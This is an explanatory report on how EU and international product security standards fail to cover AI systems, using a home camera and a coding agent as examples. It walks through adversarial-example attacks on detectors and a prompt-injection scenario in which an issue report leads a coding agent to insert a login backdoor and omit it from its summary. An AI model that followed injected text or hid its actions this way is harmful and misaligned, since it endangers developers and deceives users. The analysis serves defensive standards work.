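# Gaps in product security standards for AI systems and AI agents

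## What do product security standards require, and how does an AI product differ?

A product security standard sets security requirements, and usually assessment criteria, for a device or program that a company places on the market. Typical requirements cover passwords, encryption, software updates and how vulnerability reports are handled. Manufacturers use these standards as design checklists, test laboratories use them to examine products, and lawmakers rely on them to turn broad legal duties into requirements an engineer can test. Standards bodies wrote most of these standards for conventional software, which does only what its code specifies.

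Many products now also contain an AI model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Attackers can mislead a model with a crafted input, redirect it with text, or exploit the software tools it can call. A standard has a coverage gap if a product can meet all its requirements and still be vulnerable to such an attack. Whether a given standard has one depends on its wording and on how testers apply it.

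### From a threat to a verdict

Most product security standards have the same basic structure. A committee identifies a threat and writes a requirement to address it, then a tester applies an assessment criterion to the product and reaches a verdict. Default passwords are a good example because every step is public. If a manufacturer ships every unit with the same password, an attacker who learns it can take over the entire product line.

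The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes a security standard for consumer devices (EN 303 645) and a companion test specification (TS 103 701). The first edition of the test specification, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), includes a model of the attacker. The attacker typically wants to recruit a class of devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and will move on to another device if this one has no basic weakness. The attacker is proficient but not an expert, has less than a month, works from public information, and can obtain fewer than a hundred sample devices.

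The requirement against this attacker is that once a device has left its factory-default state, every password must be either chosen by the user or unique to that device.

The test begins with two forms that the manufacturer fills in. One lists the provisions that the manufacturer claims the device meets. The other describes the design, including how the factory generates passwords. The laboratory first checks on paper whether the described mechanism would give every device a different password. A tester then examines the device itself, scanning the network for login mechanisms missing from the paperwork, checking that users must set the passwords the form describes as user-defined, and looking for signs that the remaining passwords were not generated as described. A related test covers the quality of pre-installed passwords. Sequences such as "password1" and "password2" fail it, as do passwords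 with an obvious link to public information such as the device's network address.

The verdict is PASS if all the criteria hold and FAIL if any do not. The laboratory can also return INCONCLUSIVE when it lacks the information or equipment to run the test properly. A device fails a provision if it fails any of that provision's test cases, and it fails overall if it fails any provision.

Some details of this scheme matter for AI products. Under ETSI's definition, a test case is complete only if the tester can assign an unambiguous verdict to every possible outcome. That is easy for a password, which is either unique or not. The scheme also deliberately excludes highly targeted or sophisticated attacks. A PASS covers only the provisions that the manufacturer claimed. These must include all the mandatory provisions, but a manufacturer can omit a recommended one with a justification and still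 pass. ETSI issued a second edition of the specification in May 2025, according to standard.md's *ETSI Mai 2025* (2025), a list of that month's ETSI publications.

### From EU law to a test

In the European Union a law now sits on top of this machinery. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), EU Regulation 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", a category that takes in both devices and software, and applies in full from December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, puts the central duties in Annex I under the name of essential requirements. Part I of the annex opens with a general duty: the product must have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to its risks. It then lists thirteen properties, each of which applies where the manufacturer's own risk assessment makes it relevant. In plain words, a product must:

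- reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- come with secure default settings and a way to return to them;
- accept security updates, automatically by default where that is suitable;
- keep out unauthorised users, for example through authentication, and report possible break-ins;
- protect the confidentiality of data, for example with encryption;
- protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised;
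- process only the data that it needs for its purpose;
- keep its essential functions available, even after an incident;
- avoid disrupting other devices and networks;
- have a small attack surface, meaning few points at which an attacker can reach it;
- limit the damage when an incident happens;
- log relevant internal activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out;
- let users delete their data and settings for good.

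Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, and several of its duties apply even if no one has found a flaw. The manufacturer must document the product's vulnerabilities and components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly, maintain a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and tell the public what it has fixed.

A phrase like "appropriate control mechanisms" is too vague to test a product against directly, so harmonised standards supply the testable detail. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the law. Under Article 27, this presumption of conformity applies only to the essential requirements that the standard covers.

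The manufacturer must then carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the requirements. For most products, the manufacturer may do this itself, under a procedure called internal control. The rules are stricter for products that the CRA classes as important or critical. Security cameras, for instance, are class I important products, so their makers can rely on internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. A finished harmonised standard can therefore let a camera maker avoid an external examination, and the wording of the standard may determine what anyone checks at all.

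The European Commission's request for these standards, *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), has 41 entries. Fifteen are horizontal, meaning that they apply to all products, and 26 are vertical, each covering a single category such as browsers or password managers. Every standard must contain a security problem definition, security objectives, technical requirements and an assessment methodology with objectively verifiable criteria. Each must also state which relevant risks it does not cover, which could reveal gaps in coverage, but only for risks the drafters have thought of. No entry names AI models or AI agents as a product category, and the closest is for smart home virtual assistants.

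### The main documents and their status

EN 303 645 is the best-known standard for consumer devices. The current edition, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), covers connected products such as door locks, baby monitors, smart speakers and smart cameras. Its security provisions fall under thirteen headings, including default passwords, software updates, secure communication, exposed attack surfaces and the validation of input data. The provisions mostly describe outcomes and leave the means to the manufacturer. ETSI describes the standard as a baseline against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, and says other documents should add detailed requirements for specific devices.

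The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62443 series covers industrial products. Part 4-1, published in 2018, governs how a manufacturer develops products. Its requirements fall into eight practices, from specifying security requirements through secure implementation and testing to managing updates. Part 4-2, published in 2019, governs the component itself, such as a controller, a network device or a software application. It has seven groups of requirements, including user authentication, control over what each user may do, system integrity and restricted data flow. The requirements come in four security levels, the lowest for casual or accidental misuse and the highest for attackers with extensive resources. Both parts are also European standards, but following them gives a product a presumption of conformity with the CRA only if they are cited in the Official Journal.

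The EN 40000 series is the new horizontal set of standards for the CRA. It will consist of a vocabulary, a standard on principles and risk management, a catalogue of security controls, and a standard on handling vulnerabilities. The principles are in the draft of part 1-2, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Each of its core clauses sets out the input to an activity, the requirement, the output, and the assessment criteria. An assessor therefore mostly examines the manufacturer's own analysis of context, threats and risks. CEN put the draft out for comment in October 2025. In May 2026 the standards catalogue still listed it as unpublished and forecast publication on 28 February 2027. The Commission had asked for the framework standard by 30 August 2026.

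The vertical standards were due by 30 October 2026, a year before most of the detailed horizontal standards they are supposed to build on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted seventeen vertical standards in development at ETSI as of April 2026, for categories including operating systems, browsers, firewalls and connected consumer devices. Mature drafts were open to the public.

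### What these standards take for granted

None of these documents states its assumptions about software outright, but all of them seem to share three, which can be inferred from how their requirements and tests work.

The first assumption is that code fixes behaviour. A laboratory examines one software version on a few units, and the result counts for every unit running that version. Under the CRA's procedure for outside examination, a notified body likewise examines the documentation and specimens, then issues a certificate for the whole product type. This is sound if identical software responds identically and the design documents specify the expected response.

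The standards also assume that a flaw can be located and patched. For example, Part II of the CRA's Annex I requires a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the product's components), so that when someone finds a flaw in a component, the manufacturer can tell which products contain it. The manufacturer then releases a security update and publishes a description of the vulnerability it fixed. CEN's examples of good practice also concern conventional software flaws. One is the use of memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a whole class of coding errors.

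Finally, the standards assume that a product can distinguish instructions from data. The CRA's integrity requirement lists data, commands, programs and configuration as separate things to protect. Another of CEN's examples, non-executable pages, depends entirely on this distinction. The operating system marks a region of memory as data only, and the processor will not run any code an attacker writes there.

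Ordinary software does not always fit these assumptions either. Some faults appear only when two events happen in an unlucky order, and some weaknesses lie in a product's overall design rather than in any single line of code. The assumptions are still good approximations, and decades of security practice rest on them. The CRA's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks does not depend on them, but the specific requirements do, and the tests do most of all.

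### How a model and an agent work

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set by training. To build a model that detects people, for example, developers collect images and label the people in them. For each image, the training software compares the model's output with the label and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The resulting weights make the average error over the training images small, but they don't guarantee a correct output for any particular new image.

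Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A detector takes in a picture and returns boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Ordinary code then compares each score with a threshold, say 0.6, and acts on the result.

An AI model that detects people in pictures is trained on examples rather than programmed with rules for what a person looks like. It can miss someone standing in plain view even when the inference code has no errors and the weights are exactly the ones the manufacturer intended. With fixed weights, the detector will normally give the same output for the same picture, as an ordinary program would. But no design document lists the correct output for every possible picture, and engineers cannot trace a wrong output to a line of code they could correct. The usual remedy is more training, which changes many weights at once and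 can change the outputs for other pictures too.

A language model's input is a text prompt, which the software breaks into short pieces called tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick often involves some chance, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. This may make it hard for a tester to reach one clear verdict per test case.

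The prompt also usually combines the vendor's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task involves in a single sequence of tokens. Special markers can show where one part ends and the next begins. The model has learned in training to treat the parts differently, and it mostly does, but nothing enforces the separation the way a processor blocks code from running in memory marked as data.

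On its own, a language model only produces text. It affects the outside world through tool calls. A tool call is a piece of output, in an agreed format, that names an action and its details, such as sending an email or running a command. Ordinary software recognises the format and carries out the action. An AI agent puts this into a loop:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, the user's task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
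2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call.
3. The software carries out the call, in some products only after the user has approved it.
4. The software adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

Nannini and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, works through intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. They also note that the EU's AI Act does not define agents, since it regulates AI systems in general.

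Most of an AI product is ordinary software, including its logins, network connections, stored data and update mechanism. Existing standards apply to these parts as well as they do to other software.

### Two example products

The first example is a home security camera that detects people. It connects to the household's wireless network and sends video to a phone app. Several times a second, a model on the camera scores how likely it is that the picture shows a person. When the score passes a threshold, the camera saves a recording and alerts the owner.

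Existing standards cover this product extensively. Smart cameras are within the scope of EN 303 645, the CRA lists security cameras among its important products, and the Commission has requested a vertical standard for smart home security products. ETSI's test specification uses a fictional network camera as its sample device. Yet these documents mostly treat a camera as a networked computer with a lens. CEN's draft, for example, illustrates a network camera's functions with recording optical signals and making the recordings available over a network. This is only an illustration and doesn't show that other functions were deliberately excluded. But none of the thirteen headings of EN 303 645 covers whether the camera notices intruders, which is what its owner bought it to do.

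The other product is a coding agent that a vendor sells as an extension for a code editor. It can read and change a project's files, open web pages, read issue reports (users' descriptions of bugs), and run commands on the developer's computer. It also holds a repository access token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it read and change the project's shared code. These powers are fairly ordinary. The coding agents that Nannini and colleagues describe write code, run tests, commit changes to the repository, and deploy the result to a staging system, a rehearsal copy of the live one.

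Suppose a developer tells the agent to fix the bug in the latest issue report. The agent fetches the report, which a stranger wrote, and opens a web page that the report links to. It searches the project, edits two files and runs the tests. One test fails, and the error message goes into the next prompt. The agent revises its edit, reruns the tests, and uses the token to submit the change. The prompt now contains one sentence from the developer and perhaps several thousand words from other sources, and each tool call has depended on all the text in the prompt at the time.

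Far fewer standards apply to the coding agent. EN 303 645 covers devices, not programs for a developer's computer, and IEC 62443 covers industrial systems. The CRA's lists of important and critical products don't include coding tools, so the vendor could assess its own extension, and the European Commission has requested no vertical standard for these tools. Apart from the AI-specific standards now in draft, only the horizontal standards remain. Under the Commission's request, these are explicitly meant to support manufacturers whose products no vertical standard covers. A great deal therefore depends on general clauses about least privilege, attack surface and secure implementation, and on how well the vendor's risk assessment anticipates what text from a stranger could make the agent do.

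## Why do rules on input validation miss adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has crafted so that a model gives a wrong output, although the input is valid in form. For the home security camera, it might be a pattern printed on an intruder's jacket that keeps the person score below the threshold. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, calls this technique evasion and likens it to an optical illusion for the algorithm. Product security standards have clauses on hostile input, but these deal with malformed data, so they miss an image of the patterned jacket, which is well-formed.

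### What the clauses require and what a tester checks

Under provision 5.13 of ETSI's *EN 303 645* (2020), device software "shall validate data input via user interfaces", and also data that arrives through programming interfaces or between networks. In ETSI's first example, a device receives program code where it expected text and prevents the code from running. In the second, a temperature sensor receives a reading outside the possible bounds and discards it.

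ETSI's *TS 103 645* (2024), the technical specification parallel to the standard, splits the provision into one requirement for user interfaces and one for network interfaces. Both require validation "regarding unexpected data input to prevent system manipulations and failures". That purpose seems broad enough to include preventing adversarial inputs from fooling a detector.

The published test, in ETSI's *TS 103 701* (2021), is narrower and was written for the earlier wording. The laboratory first checks the documentation to confirm that the manufacturer's validation methods cover every user interface, programming interface and network connection. Validation here means checking that data has an allowed type, format, structure and value, and that items arrive in an allowed number and order. A tester then sends the device unexpected data. Suggested tools include a fuzzer, which generates large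 numbers of random or malformed inputs, and a scanner that tries known web attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. The device passes if nothing indicates that unexpected data got through and the documentation lists every interface the tester found.

The industrial standard IEC 62443-4-2 has a similar requirement, CR 3.5. *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks and countermeasures, links the 2019 version of CR 3.5 to checks on format, content and operational range. The European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC is amending the standard to fit the CRA. Its draft, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), says a component "shall validate input data received via external interfaces" if the data can affect the component's security. The guidance mentions checks on syntax, length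 and semantics, such as checks for out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data. CENELEC had finished collecting comments by June 2026 and lists August 2027 as the publication date.

The CENELEC draft comes closest to covering adversarial inputs, because its stated aim for validation is to prevent data from being misinterpreted. One of its examples is data mistaken for instructions, which is also the basis of prompt injection. An assessor could argue that a detector misinterprets a picture when it scores a person as background. But the acceptance criterion at all four security levels is that the component "is resilient against invalid input data", and the intruder's picture isn't invalid. A neighbouring requirement, CR 3.6, makes a component set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack stops it from operating normally. This doesn't help much either, since a fooled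 detector keeps running and reports no fault.

It is also unclear whether the scene in front of a camera counts as input. The ETSI provisions cover user and network interfaces, while the standard treats optics as an "external sensing capability" that the manufacturer must document for the user. The temperature example suggests that the drafters had some sensor readings in mind. The equivalent check for a camera would confirm that each frame has the right resolution and that every pixel value is within the permitted range, and an adversarial picture would pass on both counts.

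### How a valid picture misleads a model

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the simplest method for making such a picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. L is the model's error, which grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The gradient ∇L shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower that error. The sign function keeps only the direction, as plus or minus one, and ε sets the size of the change. The attacker therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error.

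A linear model shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose the camera's detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of that pixel's weight, so the total shift is:

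10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

Suppose the camera converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, as is common. A score of 1.0 becomes a probability of 0.73, which is above the alert threshold of 0.6. The attack lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.50, so the camera sends no alert. The attack changes no pixel by more than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. If the attacker skips the few pixels that are already fully black or white, every value also stays within its permitted range.

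A fuzzer is unlikely to find the problem because, if it changes each input value by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects on the score mostly cancel out. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. Getting below the alert threshold takes a shift of about 0.6, sixty times the typical random one, so a tester could run the fuzzer for years without seeing a failure.

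Real detectors are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in a nearly linear way for small changes, and attackers can repeat the step several times to correct for the difference. A burglar who can't adjust each pixel inside someone else's camera can still change a small part of the scene by a lot. In the linear example, changing 200 pixels (2% of the picture) by 0.5 each also shifts the score by 1.0. Attackers optimise a printed pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it works in practice.

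The attacker needs the gradient, and can get it by buying the same camera and extracting the model's weights. Without the manufacturer's model, the attacker can compute the pattern on a publicly available model and hope that it also fools the target, which researchers call a transfer attack.

### Results on physical and deployed systems

The experiment closest to the home camera is an old one, *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019). Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé optimised a pattern against YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. When they digitally placed the pattern over people in test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. A patch of random noise left 87% detectable, so covering part of the body does not explain the result. They also filmed a printed version, about 40 centimetres across, hiding the person who held it from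 the detector. However, they tested only the detector, not a finished product, and had full access to its weights.

Attacks have been less successful on finished products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from leading US brands. They made stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's recognition system. They had no access to the manufacturers' recognition models, so they designed the stickers using public ones. They also checked that their versions of three earlier attacks worked about as well as originally reported, or better, on the models used in the original papers.

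Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 showed no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the average understates the risk for those cars. The original paper for one of these attacks had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the car has detected a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location until it has driven past. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore fool the model at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an attacker creating a fake sign needs to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most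 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

The home camera has a similar asymmetry, because a single frame above the threshold triggers an alert. Suppose an intruder crosses the garden in ten seconds and the camera examines five frames a second. If the pattern on the intruder's jacket prevents detection in 95% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of it working in all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But a pattern that causes a false detection in only 5% of frames has a 92% chance of triggering at least one false alert, and an owner who gets enough of those may switch the alerts off. Consecutive frames look alike, so they aren't independent, and the intruder's chance of avoiding detection is higher than 8%.

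A test that scores only the model's robustness could be quite misleading, because two cameras with the same detector could differ greatly in how easy they are to evade, depending on what the surrounding software does with the detector's scores. The CRA and the ETSI standard apply to products, so a laboratory would have to attack the whole product.

### Why no software update removes the weakness

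A manufacturer can fix an SQL injection vulnerability against every attacker by rewriting the code that passes user text to the database. A detector that misses the intruder has no equivalent code to correct. The miss happens because many pixels each have a small influence on the score, and the detector relies on those same influences to recognise people.

If the manufacturer adds the pattern to the training data and retrains, the new model will probably detect people wearing it. An attacker can then compute the new model's gradient and print a different pattern. Retraining is still worth doing because it makes the published pattern useless and makes the attacker do some more work, but it deals with only one of an enormous number of inputs.

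If a trained model is used to filter out suspicious pictures before they reach the main model, an attacker can look for a pattern that fools both. A defence can also appear to work only because it makes the gradient hard to compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

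Manufacturers have better options outside the model. A camera could combine the detector with a passive infrared sensor, which responds to body heat regardless of what is printed on a jacket. Bezombes and colleagues also suggest combining AI components with other hardware or software to reduce the risk of failure, but note that this changes the cybersecurity risks of the whole system.

### What robustness training and certification guarantee

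The main defence inside the model is adversarial training. For each training picture, the software searches within a chosen distance ε of the original for the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. Ordinary training reduces the error on the original picture. The search has to run again for every picture as the weights change, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

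Adversarial training produces a model that resists the attacks its developers tried, at the sizes they tried, but does not prove that a stronger search would fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. An ordinary model classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5% under attack. The adversarially trained model classified 45.8% correctly under the paper's strongest attack, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 87.3%. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached about 74% under attack and 94% on unaltered pictures from the same collection, using far more computing power and artificially generated training data. This is a large improvement, but the model still misclassified about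 a quarter of the attacked pictures on a simple task.

Certified robustness offers an actual proof, for a particular picture and a limited set of changes. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change smaller than a certain radius can overturn it. In simplified form the radius is:

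R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here, σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, the radius is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an ordinary model of the type Cohen and colleagues used is right about 76% of the time. Their smoothed version was right 67% of the time, and for 49% of pictures it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. They used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which a cheap camera could not do several times a second.

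The certified radius is also small compared with the changes a physical attack can make. Distance is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a printed pattern covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5, the distance is about 43, more than 80 times the radius.

Other certificates target printed patterns directly. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, covers different parts of a picture in turn and compares the model's answers. On ImageNet, it classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 62.1% of pictures it could prove that no single square patch covering 2% of the picture would change the correct answer. The proof does not cover larger patches, and the figures are for naming the main object in a photograph, which is easier than finding every person in a scene.

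A standards committee could write a requirement around numbers like these, but it would have to decide which changes count and what share of pictures must hold up. Every owner would also have to accept a camera that may make more mistakes on ordinary nights, in return for protection against an attack that few of them will face. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues wrote that measuring and certifying adversarial robustness was still an active research area, and warned that technology at that stage may be too immature to standardise fully.

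### Is this a gap or a deliberate limit?

The first of two reasonable objections to calling this a coverage gap is that ETSI designed EN 303 645 to stop elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, and states that the standard does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated ones. On this view, the standard was never meant to cover a burglar in a specially printed jacket. That is a fair defence of the committee, but it doesn't change what a buyer can conclude from a PASS. The attack may not stay sophisticated either, since anyone can print a published pattern.

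The other objection is that AI is software, so software standards already apply to it. Bezombes and colleagues largely take this position. They argue, for instance, that existing controls on data manipulation can partly address poisoned training data, given guidance on how to apply them. But they find that existing standards do not fully reflect the inherent features of machine learning, including a range of possible inputs too large to test exhaustively and outputs that can change a great deal when the input changes slightly. Both would be problems for guidance on applying provision 5.13 to a detector.

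Vehicle rules are a harder test of the claim because cars have relied on cameras and trained models for years. UN Regulation No. 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to assess the threats listed in its Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. The list covers attacks on back-end servers, communication channels, software updates and stored data, as well as spoofed messages such as false satellite positioning signals. It does not include stickers on road signs, but these could still count as another relevant risk, so a manufacturer that knows about Wang and colleagues' results would struggle to justify leaving stickers out of its assessment.

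ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that many manufacturers use to meet the regulation, works in much the same way. It sets out how to identify threats, trace attack paths and rate how feasible each attack is, but it does not prescribe particular technologies or solutions. A team could use this process to assess an adversarial sticker, but a team that had never heard of such stickers could also complete it without anything in the method alerting them to the threat.

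ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors, hardware faults or insufficient outputs in AI components. A missed stop sign is clearly an insufficient output. But safety engineers usually ask how often a dangerous condition will occur in normal traffic, and an attacker can create the condition on purpose. A detector that fails on one sign in ten million might be acceptable in normal traffic, but not once someone works out how to make a sign that it misses.

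The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more explicit than EN 303 645. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lists model evasion as a cybersecurity threat and describes it as crafting or modifying inputs to make a model classify them wrongly. The EU's AI Act also names adversarial examples, for high-risk systems. But the FDA guidance is a set of recommendations and gives no minimum level of robustness. Two companies that make software to look for tumours in scans could test their products against attackers of very different strength, and a reviewer could not tell from the guidance alone which test was good enough.

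## Why do rules against code injection miss prompt injection?

A crafted picture can make the home camera miss an intruder. Crafted text can do more to an agent, because a language model's output may be a tool call, and the attacker can try to choose which one. In an injection attack, a system treats someone else's data as a command. Conventional software can reliably prevent this by keeping data separate from commands, and standards can require manufacturers to do so. But this fix doesn't work for a language model, which has no boundary between data and commands.

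### How secure coding stops SQL injection

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. Careless code pastes whatever the person typed into the middle of an SQL command and sends the whole string to the database, which uses punctuation to identify where the surname ends. An attacker can type a surname, punctuation that closes it, and then a new command, and the database will run that command too.

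A parameterised query removes the ambiguity. The program first sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database parses it to determine which operation to run. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with stored surnames. If an attacker types a command instead of a surname, the database searches for a customer with that text as their surname and finds none.

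Parameterising database queries works for every possible input, including attacks that no one has thought of yet. It is also easy to check, because a reviewer or an automated tool can search the source code for any query that is not parameterised. IEC 62443-4-1 requires manufacturers to follow secure coding standards, which is where a rule requiring parameterised queries belongs. A tester can then try SQL injection on the finished product.

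The approach has worked well against SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. But the main argument of the article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), is that the same fix won't work for language models.

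### Why a language model has no equivalent

The NCSC itself had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future" (Malwarebytes, *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*, 2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix.

The difference becomes clear if one follows the coding agent's prompt through the model. The vendor's instructions, the developer's request and the text of the issue report, with markers between them, reach the model as one list of tokens, and it processes them all with the same weights, no matter who wrote them. It gives each possible next token a score z, which the software turns into a probability:

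pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The issue report and the vendor's instructions affect the result in the same way, by raising some scores and lowering others. With a parameterised query, the database fixes the command before it processes the surname, but the model has no such step before it processes the stranger's text.

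Training usually keeps the model on the developer's task. Model developers train on many prompts in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's, and adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to ignore the document's instruction. The trained model mostly gives the vendor's instructions priority over the user's, and gives both priority over retrieved text. But this priority is only a learned tendency, so it is most reliable on text that resembles the training examples. An attacker can look for wording that makes an unwanted tool call more likely again.

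The markers don't solve this. The vendor's software can prevent outsiders from inserting a genuine marker, so the model gets accurate information about where the issue report begins and ends, but how much that information changes the output still depends on training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a large public contest in which imitation markers typed as ordinary text were among the most effective tricks against both Claude and GPT models. A database, by contrast, would treat an imitation boundary inside a surname as part of the surname.

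*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) describes the same problem across the whole system. In an agent, natural language is at once the input, the program logic and the format its components use to communicate.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Engineers can normally fix this flaw, but he argues that with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He is writing about current models, and says only that the problem may never be fully fixed. A new kind of model might enforce the boundary between instructions and data, but a standard has to cover products already on sale.

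### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the product. They might want the model to reveal the vendor's hidden instructions or perform a task the vendor has ruled out. This matters a lot for a customer service bot that can issue refunds, but much less for the coding agent, whose user can already run any command on their own computer.

In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the product but writes something that the product later reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats this as an instruction. Product security standards cover logins extensively, but this attacker never logs in, and the recruiter who does is the victim.

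Indirect injection also seems to be harder to prevent. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed against one in 10,000 direct attacks and about one in 35 indirect attacks. The two sets of attacks may not be equally well designed, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide.

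Prompt injection is hard to prevent partly because an agent often needs to act on what it reads. A good issue report lists the commands that reproduce the bug, and the developer wants the agent to run them. If the vendor trained the model to ignore every instruction in an issue report, the agent would be much worse at fixing bugs. The model therefore has to separate helpful instructions from harmful ones, even though both are ordinary sentences written by strangers.

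### From an issue report to an unwanted action

An attack on the coding agent could go like this:

1. A stranger posts an issue report on a public project. Most of it describes a real bug, but one passage presents an extra change to the login code as a normal part of the fix. The change would let the stranger in.
2. The developer asks the agent to fix the bug. The agent's software downloads the report from the right server, over an encrypted connection, and adds it to the prompt.
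3. The model calculates its output from the whole prompt. If the passage works, the output includes a tool call that edits the login code.
4. The software confirms that the call names a real tool and has the right format, then makes the edit with the developer's permissions.
5. The agent fixes the real bug too, runs the tests, and submits both changes with the repository access token. Its summary for the developer mentions only the bug.

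Dziemian and colleagues included similar scenarios. In one, a coding agent is asked to fix a bug, and the attacker tries to make it insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. The contest organisers placed the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final response gave no sign of it. Agents usually keep a log of their tool calls, but the logs are so long that few users would spot the extra edit.

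Suppose a tester checks this agent against the clauses on hostile input. The issue report is well-formed text of a permitted length, and it arrives through an interface the vendor has documented. ETSI's example of a device that receives program code where it expected text doesn't fit, because the software expected text and got it. A scanner for SQL injection finds nothing, since the agent builds its database queries properly. Memory protection doesn't help, because the attacker never runs their own code. The agent's software works as its programmers intended. Narrower permissions could limit the damage, but they wouldn't stop the model from producing the tool call.

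### EchoLeak: a documented case

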